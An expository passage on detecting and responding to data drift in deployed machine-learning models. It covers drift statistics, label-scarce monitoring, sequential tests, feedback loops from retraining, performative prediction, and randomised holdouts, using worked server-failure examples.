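The benefit of retraining depends on the length of time tested. In *McUDI*, Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues (2024) tested random forests on Backblaze data from 2015 alone. Over 25 weeks, the ROC AUC was 0.90 for a model that never changed and 0.91 for one retrained every week. In the 18-month test by Lyu's team, the gap for the same type of model was about four times as large. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues also found that a model trained on one month of disk data typically made significantly more errors the next month. With millions of records, a change can be statistically significant and still have little effect on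 how well the model ranks disks.

The design of a study also affects how much accuracy a model appears to lose. On the Google data, their unchanged model scored 0.83 and the retrained one 0.87, a larger gap than between the 0.96 and 0.97 that Lyu's team reported for the same dataset. One possible reason is that they rescaled the features using only data from the training period. They point out that earlier work used the whole dataset for this, including later data that a live system would not yet have. An old model may therefore appear more durable in an experiment than in use.

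Detectors also hold up better against attacks they already know. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* reports a test on the corrected CICIDS2017 data in which researchers trained detectors on the earliest 70% of each type of traffic and tested them on the latest 30%. A random forest still caught 99.5% of the attacks. When the researchers left one family of attacks out of the training data at a time, it caught an average of 70% of the attacks in the missing family, and another common type of model caught only 37%. Even with known attacks, the random forest's false alarms rose from the intended 1% of benign connections to 1.6%. The recording lasted five days, so the test is weak evidence of how the detector would perform after a year.

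Stable features also help limit the loss of accuracy. Haque and colleagues ran their malware test on an older dataset, API Graph, whose features changed less from year to year. A detector trained on apps from 2012 had an F1 of 0.86 on apps from 2013 and 0.67 on those from 2014, but levelled off at about 0.68 from 2015 to 2018. They also looked at ten malware families that appeared in every year of their own dataset up to 2024. Most kept similar features throughout, but a few changed abruptly around 2017 and 2018. How much accuracy a detector loses therefore depends partly on which families an operator faces.

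A detector may also last longer if it examines what a program does instead of matching it to past examples. *Moirae* and *MARD* both present systems of AI agents that do this. *Moirae* runs each app and observes its behaviour, without training on labelled malware, and its accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92% from 2017 to 2021. *MARD* reasons about the purpose of the code and kept its F1 above 0.84 over the same five years. But *Moirae* caught only about 77% of the malware from 2021, because some malicious apps act only under conditions that the test run did not create. The AI models inside these agents were also probably trained on material from after 2021, which may have included information about the malware of those years. The older detectors had no such advantage, so a fairer test would use malware that appeared after the agents' training data ended.

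## Detecting drift in operation

Researchers who studied disks, jobs and malware measured the loss of accuracy afterwards, when they had a label for every record. An operator has to notice the loss while the model is in use, and the labels needed to detect it often arrive late or never. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that a bank may learn of a fraud only after an investigation, a customer's report or a disputed payment, and of a loan default only months after it lent the money.

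Suppose the server company's model predicts whether a server will fail within seven days. If a server that the model passed as healthy crashes within that time, engineers know about the mistake at once. They can confirm a false alarm only after the server has stayed in use for seven days without crashing. If they drain the server, they can't tell whether it would have crashed, a problem that a later section discusses. An operator that cannot wait can test the inputs for changes or estimate the model's accuracy without labels.

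### Tests on inputs

An input test compares a feature's recent values with its values in a reference period, usually that of the training data. The population stability index (PSI), which banks use to monitor credit scoring, sorts the values into bins. If q is the share of reference values in a bin and p is the share of recent values, then

PSI = Σ (p − q) ln(p / q)

where the sum runs over all bins. The two factors always have the same sign, so a change in either direction raises the index. Here is the calculation for server temperatures in three bins:

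| Temperature | Reference share (q) | Recent share (p) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 65°C | 70% | 50% | 0.067 |
| 65 to 75°C | 25% | 30% | 0.009 |
| Above 75°C | 5% | 20% | 0.208 |

The index is about 0.28. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual rule of thumb, under which a value below 0.1 means no substantial change and a value of 0.25 or more means a substantial one. Almost three quarters of the index comes from the hottest bin, which started small and quadrupled.

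The rule does not account for the number of records or bins. With 50 servers and ten equal bins, chance alone would typically produce a PSI of about 0.17, which the rule classes as a small change. With 10,000 servers, chance would produce less than 0.001. The index also becomes infinite if a bin is empty in only one of the two periods, and it does not detect movement within a bin, such as a server going from 76°C to 95°C when both temperatures fall in the top bin.

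The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test does not need bins. For every temperature t, it compares F(t), the share of values at or below t, in the two periods, and takes the largest gap:

D = max |F_reference(t) − F_recent(t)|

In the table, the gap is 20 percentage points at 65°C and 15 at 75°C, so D is at least 0.20. The test gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if nothing had changed. With enough records, even a trivial change produces a tiny p-value. In an example from Du Pisanie and colleagues, a group's share moves from 50% to 50.5% in a sample of 100,000. The p-value is 0.15%, so the change is statistically significant, but most banks would ignore it. The researchers suggest measuring the size of a change instead, for instance by adding the smaller of the two shares in each bin. For the server temperatures, this gives an overlap of 50 + 25 + 5 = 80%.

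Both tests examine one feature at a time. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole records, using a function that scores how similar two records are:

MMD² = average similarity within the reference period + average similarity within the recent period − 2 × average similarity between the periods

Suppose half the servers used to be hot and busy and the other half cool and idle. After a faulty join, half appear hot and idle and the other half cool and busy. Each feature is still split evenly, so neither PSI nor KS detects the change. MMD compares whole records using a similarity score. If the score is 1 when two records match on both features, 0.5 when they match on one and 0.25 when they match on neither, the average is 0.625 within each period and 0.5 between them, so MMD² is 0.25. If records that match on neither feature scored 0 instead, MMD² would be zero and MMD would miss the change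 too. The changes MMD can detect therefore depend on the engineer's choice of similarity function. MMD also has to compare every pair of records, including 100 million pairs between two periods of 10,000 records each, so engineers often use a sample.

None of these statistics measures harm. Leest and colleagues note that practitioners use drift metrics in place of accuracy, although the two are only weakly correlated. The tests also cannot identify the source of a change. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a new lender that checks the credit file of every potential customer. A model that counts such checks would rate everyone as riskier, although nobody's finances had changed.

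### False alarms from many tests

Suppose the server company tests 200 features every morning at the 1% level, so each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm on a day when nothing has changed. The company can expect 200 × 0.01 = 2 false alarms a day. If the tests are independent, the chance of a day with none is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, so about 87% of days will have at least one. If the features are related, the average is still two, but the false alarms tend to fall on the same days.

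The company could divide the 1% by 200 and run each test at the 0.005% level. False alarms would then occur on at most 1% of days. But a normally distributed statistic would have to move 4.1 standard deviations instead of 2.6 to set off an alarm, so the company would miss more real changes.

Another approach is to test only the features that most affect the model's decisions. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues designed McUDI to do this for random forests. It keeps the features that contribute more than average to the forest's decisions and applies the KS test to them. This left about 7 of 19 features in the Backblaze disk data and 9 of 15 in the Google job data. The researchers counted a period as a real drift if the model's error rate differed significantly from its error rate in the previous period.

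On the disk data, McUDI detected 69% of the drifts and raised no alarm in 44% of the periods without drift. The KS test on all features detected 72% but raised no alarm in only 9% of the periods without drift. McUDI's balanced accuracy, the average of its two percentages, was 0.57 on the disk data. On the job data, where both methods raised an alarm in almost every period, it was 0.42. Raising an alarm in every period would have scored 0.5.

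McUDI still needed fewer labels than retraining after every period, about 3.75 million instead of 4.01 million for the disks (6% fewer) and 304,000 instead of 334,000 for the jobs (9% fewer). ROC AUC was the same as with regular retraining for the disks and 0.01 lower for the jobs. The savings were small because McUDI triggered retraining in about 23 of 25 weeks on the disk data. The disk model lost only 0.01 in ROC AUC without any retraining, so a more selective detector could have saved far more labels.

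### Why inputs alone cannot reveal pure concept drift

Even a perfect test for drift in a model's inputs cannot detect a change in how those inputs relate to outcomes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 servers report memory errors, and the model flags those 100 as likely to crash. Before a firmware update, 40 of them crash. After the update, the readings are the same but only 2 of the flagged servers crash, so the share of correct flags falls from 40% to 2%.

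Any input test uses only the readings, which are identical before and after the update, so it must give the same result both times. A test that raised an alarm after the update would also have raised one before it, when the model was working well. Neither a better statistic nor more servers would help, because only the outcomes distinguish the two cases.

Detectors that use only inputs assume that concept drift comes with input drift. This is often true, but *Time to Retrain?* (Pham, Premkumar and colleagues, 2024) describes an exception. In a month of router data from the telecommunications company Ericsson, equipment upgrades twice changed how packet delay and stability related to congestion in the next hour, while the distribution of the inputs stayed the same.

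### Tests on errors

Once labels arrive, an operator can test the model's mistakes directly. The Drift Detection Method (DDM) tracks the error rate p over the t predictions so far and its standard error, s = √(p(1 − p) / t). It remembers the values at which p + s was lowest, and raises an alarm when

p + s > p_min + 3 s_min

Suppose a model has made 1,000 predictions with an error rate of 5%, and the rate then doubles to 10%. The threshold is about 7.1%, and DDM reaches it after roughly 400 more predictions. If the model had first made 10,000 predictions at 5%, DDM would need almost 1,000 predictions after the change, because it averages the new errors over a longer record.

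ADWIN (adaptive windowing) deals with this by forgetting. It keeps a window of recent errors and tries many ways of cutting it into an older and a newer part. If the average errors of the two parts differ by more than

√( ln(4n / δ) / 2m )

it reports a change and drops the older part. Here n is the number of predictions in the window, δ is the false-alarm rate that the operator accepts, and m = n₀n₁ / (n₀ + n₁) for parts of length n₀ and n₁. The formula makes no assumption about how common errors are, and this caution costs time. With 10,000 old predictions and δ = 1%, ADWIN would need about 4,500 new ones to confirm a rise from 5% to 10%. Working versions use a tighter formula that takes the variance of the errors into account.

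Rare outcomes slow down any such test. The server model scores 10,000 servers a day, but only about 20 are failing, so one day's estimate of the share it catches has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. With a week of data, the error is still more than 3 points. A drop from 80% to 75% could last for weeks before the engineers were sure of it.

DDM and ADWIN also need a label for every prediction, which few operators can afford. Pham and colleagues developed CDSeer to manage with less than 1%:

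1. The program groups the latest 1,000 records into clusters of similar records.
2. An expert labels one record from each cluster, and can swap it for another in the same cluster that is easier to judge.
3. The program spreads these labels to similar records and trains a second model, the inspector, on them.
4. It applies an ordinary error test, the Page–Hinkley test, to the disagreements between the inspector and the model in use. If they disagree much more often than before, it raises an alarm.

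The CDSeer paper compares its method with ECHO, an earlier method that also needs some labels, and with the Page–Hinkley test, which used a full set of labels.

| Data | Method | Alarms that were correct | Drifts caught | Records labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ericsson routers | Page–Hinkley | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Ericsson routers | ECHO | 14% | 100% | 48% |
| Ericsson routers | CDSeer | 71% | 100% | 0.6% |
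| Google jobs | Page–Hinkley | 69% | 54% | 100% |
| Google jobs | ECHO | 1% | 75% | 92% |
| Google jobs | CDSeer | 18% | 36% | 0.8% |

On the router data, CDSeer asked the experts for labels 80 times in the month, compared with 22,459 times for ECHO, a large practical gain because experts can plan for 80 requests. But the data contain only two drifts, so CDSeer's perfect detection score is based on very few cases. With a window of 500 records instead of 1,000, the share of drifts it caught fell to 60%. Better detection also did little for the model's accuracy, which was 96.6% without a detector, 96.8% with CDSeer and 97.9% with Page–Hinkley and all the labels.

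CDSeer did much worse on the Google jobs, where it missed almost two thirds of the drifts it was tested against. Nobody knows when drifts occurred in that dataset, so the researchers used as their reference the alarms of a Page–Hinkley test on a model that was never updated. CDSeer may have missed real drifts, or the reference may be wrong.

### Estimates of accuracy without labels

An operator with no new labels can still estimate accuracy by making an assumption about what has changed. The simplest method is to assume that the model's own probabilities are still correct. If the model gives each of 100 servers a 24% risk of failure, the operator expects 24 of them to fail. This assumption failed in the earlier example, where new firmware slowed the fans and the number of flagged servers rose from 66 to 515 a day. At the old rate of 24%, about 125 of those flags would be correct, but the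 true number was still 16.

Importance weighting estimates a model's error rate on new inputs from old, labelled records, counting each record more or less heavily so that together they resemble the new inputs. Suppose the model's error rate was 1% for servers below 65°C, 2% for those between 65 and 75°C, and 10% for hotter ones. If these groups made up 70, 25 and 5% of the old records, the overall error rate was 1.7%. If they make up 50, 30 and 20% of the new inputs, the estimate rises to 3.1%. The method assumes that servers with the same readings carry the same risk as before. It also needs enough old records from the groups that have become more common. In this example, each labelled server above 75°C counts four times, so almost two thirds of the estimated error comes from a group that made up 5% of the old records.

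Optimal transport instead assumes that the servers and their outcomes are the same as before and only the recorded values have changed. It pairs each new record with an old one so that the total change in values is as small as possible, and reuses the old labels.

Leest and colleagues tested both methods on a model that predicts which customers of a music streaming service will cancel. In one scenario, they increased the share of customers with little activity. In another, they imitated a failed join by setting activity to zero for a random half of customers. A third scenario combined the two. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score.

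| What changed | Importance weighting | Optimal transport | Assuming no change in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behaviour | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| A failed join | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Both | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.06 |

Each method worked well when its assumption held, but otherwise its estimate was worse than assuming that accuracy hadn't changed. After the failed join, for example, importance weighting treated active customers as if they were about to leave because their recorded activity was zero. When both changes happened at once, neither method gave a useful estimate.

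They propose recording what happens in the pipeline, such as which rows failed to join. Engineers can then reproduce the same fault in old, labelled data, reweight those data for any change in the customers, and measure how the model performs. In tests on real datasets with simulated faults, separating pipeline faults from changes in the customers generally gave better estimates. Engineers can also use the method to decide what to repair first, since a short delay in one important feature may harm the model's performance much more than a failed join that empties a whole group of columns.

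The proof from the memory-error example applies here too. Every label-free estimate is calculated from new inputs and old data, so it is the same whether 40 or 2 of the flagged servers crash.

### Sequential tests for harmful shifts

Repeating a test every day creates the same problem as testing many features. A single daily test at the 1% level has a 97% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, if the days are independent. Sequential tests instead limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long they run.

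*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) builds on a test that Podkopaev and Ramdas introduced in 2022. The earlier test calculates a cautious upper limit for the model's error rate before deployment and a cautious lower limit for its average error rate since deployment. It raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than a tolerance the operator chooses, so harmless input drift shouldn't set it off. The test requires labels, but a 2024 version by Amoukou and colleagues works without them by assuming that the model's probabilities are well calibrated, which is hard to verify.

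Zhang and colleagues combine a few true labels with many artificial ones from a second model. Suppose the second model flags 6% of 1,500 unlabelled predictions as errors. On 100 predictions with true labels, it flags 5%, but 8% are actually wrong. Its estimate is therefore 3 percentage points too low, and the corrected estimate is 6 + 3 = 9%. The corrected estimate is unbiased even if the second model is poor, although a better one makes it more precise.

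They tested this with one true label for every 15 unlabelled records. In an image recognition task, the error rate passed the permitted level at step 600. Their method raised an alarm at about step 760 and the labels-only test at about step 800, while a test without labels raised none in the time available. For a language model answering questions, the error rate passed the limit at step 280, their method raised an alarm at about step 500, and the labels-only test did so at about step 530. Their method shortened the delay by 12 to 20% compared with the labels-only test.

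The guarantee against false alarms also requires the labelled records to be a random sample of current cases, a condition many operators don't meet. Records from customer complaints and crashed servers are not a random sample, so the server company would have to inspect some servers chosen at random.

Averaging over the whole time since deployment adds a further delay. Suppose a model works normally for 300 days, its error rate then rises by 5 percentage points, and the tolerance is 2 points. Even if the operator knew every error rate exactly, the average would take another 200 days to exceed the tolerance. Restarting the test each month would shorten the delay, but each restart brings a new chance of a false alarm. Zhang and colleagues note that other sequential tests check for a high error rate at any moment instead of a lasting decline.

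With logs and other text, engineers also have to decide in advance which kind of change to measure. A narrow measure misses unexpected changes, while a broad one is less sensitive. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) proposes a monitor that continually updates its estimate of what is changing, as if placing a series of bets, and still controls the average time until a false alarm. This control is approximate and improves with more reference data. On three real datasets, including one from an AI system that writes medical notes, such monitors detected shifts faster than fixed ones at the same false-alarm level.

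### Slow drift and sudden attacks

An alarm does not show whether someone caused the change on purpose. In their May 2025 guidance, the NSA and its partner agencies say that gradual change is more likely to be drift and that abrupt, dramatic change is more likely to be an attack, because attackers often want to alter a model's behaviour quickly and by a lot.

However, many abrupt changes have innocent causes. The guidance lists a switch from miles to kilometres as one cause of drift. Another is a merger, after which an AI system might mistake employees' new access patterns for a security threat. The lockdowns of 2020 disrupted forecasts within weeks. During Cloudflare's outage in November 2025, engineers first suspected an attack, but the cause was a change to database permissions.

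The rule also doesn't account for how rare attacks are. If a company has 50 harmless abrupt changes and one attack a year, an abrupt change is harmless 50 times out of 51, even if every attack is abrupt.

Attackers can also alter data gradually to avoid detection. Suppose someone who controls the program that collects temperatures raises the readings by 0.1 degrees a day. The company's validation program compares each day's average with the past seven days, and the average normally varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees. Each new value is only 0.4 degrees above the seven-day average, or 0.8 standard deviations, well below the alarm threshold of three. After 80 days, the readings are eight degrees too high. A comparison with a fixed reference period would have raised an alarm after about two weeks, but it would also react to an ordinary warm season. In a real case of slow, hostile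 change, malware authors gradually changed their methods over the years in which the Android detectors lost accuracy.

The speed of drift is therefore weak evidence of its cause. It is a better guide to how quickly an operator should act, because an abrupt change can do a lot of damage before anyone explains it. To find the cause, engineers can check the lineage records for a recent change to a program, sensor or table, and see who made it.

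### What practitioners still cannot monitor

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST, held three workshops on monitoring in 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. Staff from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts took part in the workshops. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) groups the participants' comments into gaps, obstacles and open questions. It collects expert views, mostly about generative AI, and does not measure how common each problem is.

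Participants still raised several problems that the statistical methods try to avoid. They asked how to tell when a model has become stale, and said they lacked good labelled data to compare its outputs with. They also wanted agreed baselines, and thresholds at which a deviation should trigger a review. If a model predicts server failures, the company can wait and count the crashes. But an agent's diagnosis or choice of repair may never get a clear label, because several answers can be acceptable and nobody knows what the other repairs would have done.

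Scattered logs are another obstacle. When a system runs on many machines, each part keeps its own records, and communication delays make it impossible to capture every agent's state at the same instant. Engineers may then be unable to tell what information an agent had when it acted. Participants also said that each use of AI needs its own metrics, which makes it hard to build one monitoring platform for a whole company.

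According to Rao and colleagues, participants had also not settled how often to monitor, or whether elapsed time or a particular event should prompt a new evaluation. Some effects appear only over long periods, and tracking them takes extra logging. The participants were unsure what an organisation should do once its monitoring has found an anomaly.

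## Retraining models on data their own actions have changed

The usual response to drift is to retrain the model on newer data. Operators can retrain on a schedule, such as every Monday, or only when a drift detector raises an alarm. They can train on the full history or on a sliding window, which keeps only data from a recent period of fixed length.

### Schedules, drift alarms and old data

In *Is Your Anomaly Detector Ready for Change?*, Poenaru-Olaru, Karpova and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison of these policies for IT operations. They tested anomaly detectors, programs that look for unusual points in a series of measurements, on 67 hourly series of Yahoo internet traffic and 17 series of server measurements that Amazon's cloud service took every five minutes. Each detector was trained on the first half of a series and tested on the second. Scheduled retraining was weekly for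 the Yahoo series and daily for the Amazon series.

The table gives F1 scores for the program that gained most from retraining, a neural network that learns to reproduce a normal series and flags the points it reproduces badly.

| When retrained | Training data | Yahoo traffic | Amazon servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | First half only | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| After a drift alarm | Full history | 0.40 | 0.34 |
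| On a schedule | Full history | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| After a drift alarm | Sliding window | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| On a schedule | Sliding window | 0.46 | 0.37 |

Retraining on a schedule did at least as well as retraining after drift alarms in every pairing, perhaps because the drift detector missed some changes. With a sliding window, the two versions had a similar share of correct anomaly alarms, but on the Yahoo data the scheduled version found 59% of the anomalies and the one that waited for drift alarms found 55%.

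The sliding window does not suit every model. On the Yahoo data, it lowered the F1 of a program that analyses the frequencies in a series from 0.25 to 0.19, possibly because the shorter series had lost patterns the program needed. The neural network remained a weak detector after retraining, since its best version missed about two fifths of the Yahoo anomalies. The researchers did not compare computing time because the series were too short for a useful comparison.

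In their 2025 study of failure prediction models on the Backblaze, Google and Alibaba data, Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues found that retraining on a sliding window used up to 25% less electricity than retraining on the full history, with little effect on accuracy. ROC AUC was the same for the Backblaze disks, 1% higher for the Alibaba jobs and up to 1.5% lower for the Google jobs. The Google records cover only 29 days, so that model may have needed more examples.

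With the best detector for each dataset, retraining after drift alarms instead of on a schedule cut energy use by a further 40% or so on the Alibaba data, 10% on the Google data and 7% on the disk data. On the Alibaba data, a KS test on all features never raised an alarm, so the model was never retrained and lost accuracy. On the Google data, the same test was the best choice, while a KS test on only the most important features raised so many alarms that it used more energy than retraining on a schedule. An operator would have to try several detectors on its own labelled data to choose one.

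The amounts of energy were also small. For scheduled retraining with a sliding window, the highest estimate for a year was 11.1 million joules, or about 3 kilowatt-hours, for the Google model. Saving electricity is a poor reason to retrain models of this size less often. Collecting labels and checking each new model before release, which a later section covers, probably cost much more.

### A faulty value that returns as training data

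These comparisons leave out a risk of frequent retraining, because the researchers replayed recorded data that their models could not influence. In a live system, a model's actions can change the inputs and outcomes that later become its training data.

Zinkevich and colleagues describe how daily retraining can spread a small bug. In their example, a company logs its model's live inputs, joins them with labels and trains the next day's model on the result. An engineer tidying the code that supplies the inputs accidentally sets one feature to −1 for some requests. The model's predictions become less accurate for those requests, but no program reports an error. Each new model then trains on the faulty values until someone finds the bug.

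Retraining can also hide such a bug from a drift test that compares live inputs with the latest training data, because both soon contain the same share of faulty values.

How long bad data affects retraining after a repair depends on whether the model is trained on a sliding window or the full history. In the earlier example, a sensor feed was wrong for six days. With a 30-day window, those days make up a fifth of the training data at first and are gone a month later. With three years of history, they make up only about 0.5% but stay in the data permanently. Lineage records would let the engineers remove the faulty readings in both cases.

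### Failures that disappear from the records

A model can spoil its own training data even when the system has no bugs. Each day the server company drains the 66 of its 10,000 servers that its model flags. Of these, 16 were about to fail, and the model misses another 4. Drained servers cannot crash in service, so if the company's log counts only those crashes as failures, the 16 correct flags look like false alarms.

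Only 4 of the day's 20 failures remain in the data, and they are the ones without clear warning signs. Servers with high temperatures and many memory errors, about 24% of which would have crashed, now appear never to crash. The next model therefore learns that these signs are harmless.

An ordinary test would favour the new model. Judged by the company's log, the old model was wrong about all 66 servers it flagged and missed all 4 failures, so its accuracy is 99.3%. The new model, which flags nothing, scores 99.96%, but once it is in use, crashes rise from 4 to 20 a day.

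Those crashes bring the warning signs back into the data. If the company retrains every month on the previous month's records, the third model learns to flag the same servers as the first, and the fourth learns to ignore them again. Crashes then alternate monthly between 4 and 20 a day.

A long history only delays the problem. Suppose the company has a year of records from before it began draining servers, and drains any server with an estimated risk above 10%. Each month of draining adds more records of servers that had warning signs but appear healthy, and the estimate falls from 24% to below 10% after about a year and a half. From then on, the company's models switch draining off and on as the estimate crosses 10%.

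*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) uses the term outcome feedback loop when a decision changes the outcome that later models learn from, and feature feedback loop when a decision changes an input. For example, if restarting a drained server resets its error counter, the server looks healthier to the model whether or not technicians have repaired it. The paper also notes that such effects may become visible only after a model has been in use for some time.

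In Microsoft's Azure cloud service, the accuracy of failure predictions fell by about 9% after retraining, because engineers could no longer verify a predicted failure once the system had acted on it.

The company could record its drained servers differently, but each method has a weakness.

| Record for a drained server | Effect on the next model |
|---|---|
| Healthy | It learns that the warning signs are harmless. |
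| Failed | It learns that all 66 flags were right, including the 50 false alarms. |
| None, because the company leaves it out | It has almost no examples of servers with warning signs. |
| The technicians' diagnosis | It learns which servers had a faulty part, but not which would have crashed within the week. |

The diagnosis is the best of the four and may be good enough for a worn disk. It is less useful for faults that come and go, because a server with such a fault may pass every test on the technicians' bench.

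### Whether repeated retraining settles down

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues developed a general theory of such loops. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome. For instance, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes a default more likely.

Let θ stand for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of the data that arise while that model is in use. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on a record z. Retraining replaces the current model θₜ with the one that has the lowest average loss on the data that θₜ produced:

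θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over records z from D(θₜ)

A model is performatively stable if this step returns the same model. Whether repeated retraining reaches such a model depends on three quantities:

- **Sensitivity (ε)** is how strongly the model affects the data. If the parameters move by a distance of 1, the distribution moves by at most ε. The measure here is the earth mover's distance, the least work it takes to reshape one distribution into the other, as if both were piles of earth.
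- **Smoothness (β)** limits how abruptly the slope of the loss can change. If a record or the parameters move by a distance of 1, the slope changes by at most β.
- **Strong convexity (γ)** is how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum. The loss must curve at least as much as a parabola with curvature γ, so there is one clear best model, and a small change in the data cannot move it far.

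If εβ/γ is less than 1, retraining converges on a single stable model, and each round multiplies the distance to that model by at most εβ/γ. Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail to converge if any of the conditions is missing.

A small example has only one parameter, the number of crashes that the server company predicts per day. The company plans preventive maintenance according to this forecast. It would have 30 crashes a day without maintenance, and each predicted crash leads to enough work to prevent half a crash, so

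crashes = 30 − 0.5 × forecast

If the loss is half the squared error, β and γ are both 1. In this example, ε is 0.5. A forecast of 30 leads to 15 crashes. The retrained model predicts 15, which leads to 22.5 crashes, and the next forecast of 22.5 leads to 18.75. With further retraining, the forecast and the outcome both settle at 20.

Now suppose there would be 44 crashes without maintenance, and each predicted crash leads to maintenance that prevents 1.2 crashes. A forecast of 20 would still be right, but ε is now 1.2. If the first forecast is 21, the next two are 18.8 and 21.4, and the error grows by a fifth each round.

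*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) offers a remedy for strong effects of this kind. The training program adds a penalty, δ times the square of the prediction, to the squared error, which divides each new forecast by 1 + δ. With δ = 1, each round in the example multiplies the forecast's distance from its settling value by 0.6 instead of 1.2. The forecast then settles at 13.75, which is far too low, since 27.5 servers crash. But the company can compare three consecutive forecasts to calculate how strongly they affect the outcome, and then work out the stable value of 20. Hardt proves that this works however strong the effect is, as long as some part of the outcome does not depend on the model and the effect stays constant. If the servers are drifting at the same time, the differences between forecasts reflect both the drift and the effect of the forecasts, and the calculation can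 no longer separate the two.

Neither result covers the draining program, because the program acts on a threshold. It drains a server with an estimated risk of 10.1%, which then cannot crash, but leaves one at 9.9% in service. A tiny change in the model can therefore change the data completely, and no finite ε describes this sensitivity. Perdomo and colleagues give a minimal example in which the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half, and 1 otherwise. Retraining makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0 forever, much like the server company's alternating months.

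Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, point out that people often act on thresholds, as when doctors treat every patient above a set risk. There may then be no single stable model, but a random mixture of models can still be stable. In the simplest case, the operator could choose at random between predicting 0.5 and predicting just below 0.5. The outcome would be 0 half the time and 1 half the time, so no single model would predict it better.

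Farina and Perdomo's method finds a stable mixture however the predictions affect the data, and it needs far fewer trial models than earlier methods. The number of trial models still grows with d log(1/τ), where d is the number of parameters and τ is the error the operator will tolerate. For 100 parameters and a tolerance of 0.01, this is about 460, before further factors. Farina and Perdomo note that a large platform might deploy only a few dozen models a year, so the search could take a decade. Their proof requires a convex loss, which neural networks generally lack, and it does not cover the decision trees common in failure prediction.

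A stable model can still perform badly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a problem in which retraining converges on the only stable model, which performs worse than every other model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models lie close together if the sensitivity is low enough, so this is mainly a danger when a model strongly affects its data. The random mixture has a similar flaw. No single model would do better on the resulting data, but in the minimal case every prediction is still off by about one half. If an outcome of 1 is a crash, the crash still happens half the time. To reduce crashes, the server company needs to know what would have happened to the drained servers if it had left them alone.

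### A random sample left in service

The company can find out by leaving a random 5% of flagged servers in service. It duplicates their work on healthy servers, so that users lose nothing if one crashes. With 66 flags a day, this gives about 3.3 servers a day and 99 in 30 days. If the model is as good as before, about 24 of the 99 crash, so the company estimates that 24% of flags are correct. The standard error is

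√(0.24 × 0.76 / 99) = 0.043

or about 4 percentage points. The true share is then probably between 16% and 33%. This is too imprecise to detect a fall from 24% to 20%, and halving the error would take four times as many servers. But it is easily enough to reveal a large change. In the earlier firmware example, flags rose to 515 a day and only 3% were correct. The sample would then grow by about 26 servers a day, and four days' worth would contain about 3 crashes instead of the expected 25. Since the model predicts failures within a week, the company would know in about 11 days.

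The company also uses the sample to correct the training data. It leaves out the drained servers and counts each sampled server 20 times, since each represents 20 flagged ones. The 24 crashes in the sample then stand for about 480, or 16 a day, and adding the 4 daily crashes among unflagged servers brings the total back to 20 a day. The next model can again learn what the warning signs mean, though its estimates will be less precise than with full records because they depend heavily on a few servers.

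In exchange, the company accepts about 0.8 additional crashes a day, beyond the 4 it already has. If it observes each sampled server for a week, it also needs spare capacity for the work of about 23 servers at any time. That is a small share of a fleet of 10,000, but duplication has to work reliably, and some jobs, such as those that send payments, cannot simply run twice.

The method is unacceptable if a failure could injure someone, destroy the only copy of some data or set off failures elsewhere. A water utility should not leave a random 5% of suspect safety valves in place to improve its statistics. Random exceptions are also risky in security. If a firewall gives each request it would normally block an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. A website could give the sampled visitors a puzzle to solve instead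 of blocking them, which would reveal some of the wrongly suspected people without admitting everyone.

Researchers in medicine face the same dilemma, because a risk score can lead doctors to prevent the illness it predicts. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) proposes not calculating scores for a random group of patients. This would resemble a clinical trial, but it raises ethical questions because these patients would lose any benefit of the score. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) offers two methods for choosing the group's size. Alternatives can be less burdensome, but they require either more data, such as measurements taken after treatment, or simplifying assumptions, such as the absence of drift. The paper strongly recommends planning a model's updates before deploying it. For the server company, this would mean starting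 the sample on the day the draining program starts, since it can't reconstruct the missing outcomes later.

### Randomised repairs at Microsoft

Microsoft has run experiments of this kind on live servers. *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* (Levy, Yao et al., 2020) describes Narya, a system that predicts server failures at Azure and chooses how to respond. Before Narya, Azure treated every server it expected to fail the same way. It stopped sending the server new work and tried to move customers' virtual machines (simulated computers that share a physical one) to other servers. After seven days, it forced out any that remained and sent the server for repair. Because Azure had never tried another action, engineers could not tell whether one would have worked better.

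Narya tests the alternatives as follows:

1. It assigns each flagged server at random to one of several actions. These include moving the virtual machines, restarting the server's operating system while preserving them, and doing nothing.
2. If it flags the same server again during the experiment, it repeats the earlier action, because two results from one faulty machine are not independent.
3. It counts the interruptions to virtual machines for 10 to 30 days, including those on the servers that received the moved machines. The count starts at the decision. If it started at the action, a slow repair would look better than it was, because crashes during the wait would not count.
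4. Once a statistical test identifies the best action, Narya applies it to all such servers. It keeps counting, and starts a new experiment if interruptions rise significantly.

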